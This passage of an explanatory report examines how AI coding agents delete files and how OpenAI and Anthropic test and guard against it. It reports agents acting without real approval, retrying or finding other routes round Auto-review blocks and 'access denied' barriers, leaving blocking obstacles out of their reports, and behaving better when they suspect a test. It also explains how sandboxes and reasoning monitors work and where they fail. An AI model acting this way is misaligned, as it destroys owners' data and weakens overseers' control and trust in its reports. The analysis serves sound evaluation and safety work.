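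A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Astra's reasoning showed signs of such suspicion in 9.6 percent of the simulated endings, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, so expressed suspicion does not explain the improvement. OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra had suspicions it did not express.

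The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises and found that it often asked the user for permission before certain actions (81 percent) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 percent). In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. Nobody had approved the actions it went ahead with, just as nobody has approved an action when a model fills in "confirm=true" itself.

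GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI has added instructions in Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. Such omissions matter for disposal because a missing item is often the first sign that the agent is looking in the wrong place, as it was when Sol couldn't find the three machines.

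### Figures for Anthropic's models

Anthropic runs similar tests but uses its own tasks and scoring, so the two companies' percentages are not a sound basis for ranking them. *The Memory Trap* compares Claude models more fairly, and it found that Fable 5 was the least likely of them to act on a remembered permission.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives older figures. In Claude Code sessions where testers had supplied the opening of the model's response, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6. On another measure, Mythos Preview failed in 0.8 percent of cases and Opus 4.5 in 25 percent.

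These results agree on the direction of change but differ greatly in its size, because the tests put the models in different situations. A test that supplies the opening of a response can commit the model to a course of action before it has chosen one. Such a test shows whether the model will abandon that course, which matters for an agent halfway through a long job, but not how often it would start on it by itself. Anthropic's monitoring of actual use found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, but this figure does not measure the rate of destructive actions, which are a different kind of misbehaviour.

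### Checks before a command runs

Training makes harmful deletions less common but can't prevent them all, so developers also put barriers between the model and the files. The simplest is a sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach. By default, Codex agents running on a user's own computer can edit files only in the current project and have no internet access. An agent under those limits could not have sent the request that deleted PocketOS's volume unless the user had approved running the command outside the sandbox. But a sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it. If the user opens the choir's recordings folder as the project, the agent can delete every recording in that folder.

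In OpenAI's Codex, a second model can judge whether certain commands are safe before the agent runs them outside the sandbox, a feature called Auto-review. If the second model judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and instructs the agent not to try anything substantively similar. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code works on the same principle and stops most dangerous commands, but not all.

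A block protects the files only if the agent accepts it. OpenAI tested this by starting sessions just after Auto-review had refused something. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 percent of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. In another test, the barrier was part of the working environment, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for another way to get the same result in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its other safeguards. But a route is often blocked because the owner does not want the thing done at all, so an agent that looks for another route may be acting against the owner's wishes.

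OpenAI also monitors agents while they work. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs such as destructive changes that nobody requested, and can pause or end the session. This is most useful against damage that takes several steps. A single request deleted PocketOS's volume, so a monitor would have had to detect the plan before the agent sent the request.

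A model's written reasoning can give that warning. OpenAI found that planned deletions were more explicit in Sol's reasoning than in GPT-5.5's, which made them easier for a monitor to detect. Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour in general, and Astra can do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI expects that a monitor could still recognise many highly destructive actions from the actions alone. That is plausible for a command that wipes a disk, but less so for one that deletes a folder called "Rehearsals 2019", because the command looks the same whether or not anyone wants the recordings.

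Most of these checks end in a yes or a no, but the right response to a doubtful deletion depends on what the agent lacks. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that runs before each tool call and looks for gaps in what the user specified, what the agent has verified, and what the agent has authority to do. Depending on the gap, the agent must ask for clarification, do a limited check or refer the decision to someone else. For the choir's folder, a limited check would reveal the link to the sheet music, and the agent would refer the decision about the recordings to the conductor instead of the secretary. If both were settled, the checkpoint would still allow the agent to delete the solo with the rest of the folder.

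### Effect, authority and value in the tests

The tests mostly cover what an agent knows about its command and whether it has permission. This table sorts them by the kind of error they mainly detect.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting edits | Overwriting changes the user made during the task | Effect and authority |
| Undoing a long session | Removing the user's changes along with the agent's own | Effect |
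| Simulated workplace | Deleting or altering something without authorisation | Authority |
| Refusals and warnings | Getting round a block | Authority |
| AgentAbstain | Going ahead despite missing, contradictory or risky facts | Effect and authority |

None of these tests mainly measures whether an agent can judge what is worth keeping. In OpenAI's tests with a simulated user, the user's edits are always worth keeping, so the model never has to work out whether anybody wants them. A model could get full marks by learning to protect whatever it did not create. That is a good rule for a shared project, but it would leave the choir with a full disk. AgentAbstain comes closest, because some of its tasks involve high stakes or a risk that appears only during the work, but its designers decided in advance that the agent should stop and included a cue indicating this.

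Researchers could use the same pairing to test whether an agent recognises value. Suppose the conductor has authorised the deletion of the 2019 recordings and the agent has checked exactly what the folder holds. In one version, the choir's mailbox contains a message from the singer's sister asking whether anyone has a recording of her voice. In the other, the sister's message is about the date of a concert. A good agent would mention the solo to the conductor in the first version and delete the folder without further questions in the second. The researchers would have to let the agent read the mailbox as part of the job, because otherwise they would be rewarding it for searching private messages.

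Such a test would cover only people who had left some trace of what they wanted. If the sister had never written, the two versions would be identical and no agent could do better than chance. Developers could get some evidence about those cases by counting the deleted files that owners ask to have back. OpenAI and Anthropic already monitor what their agents do, but monitoring that covers only the session in which an agent deleted a file will miss the owner looking for it a month later.
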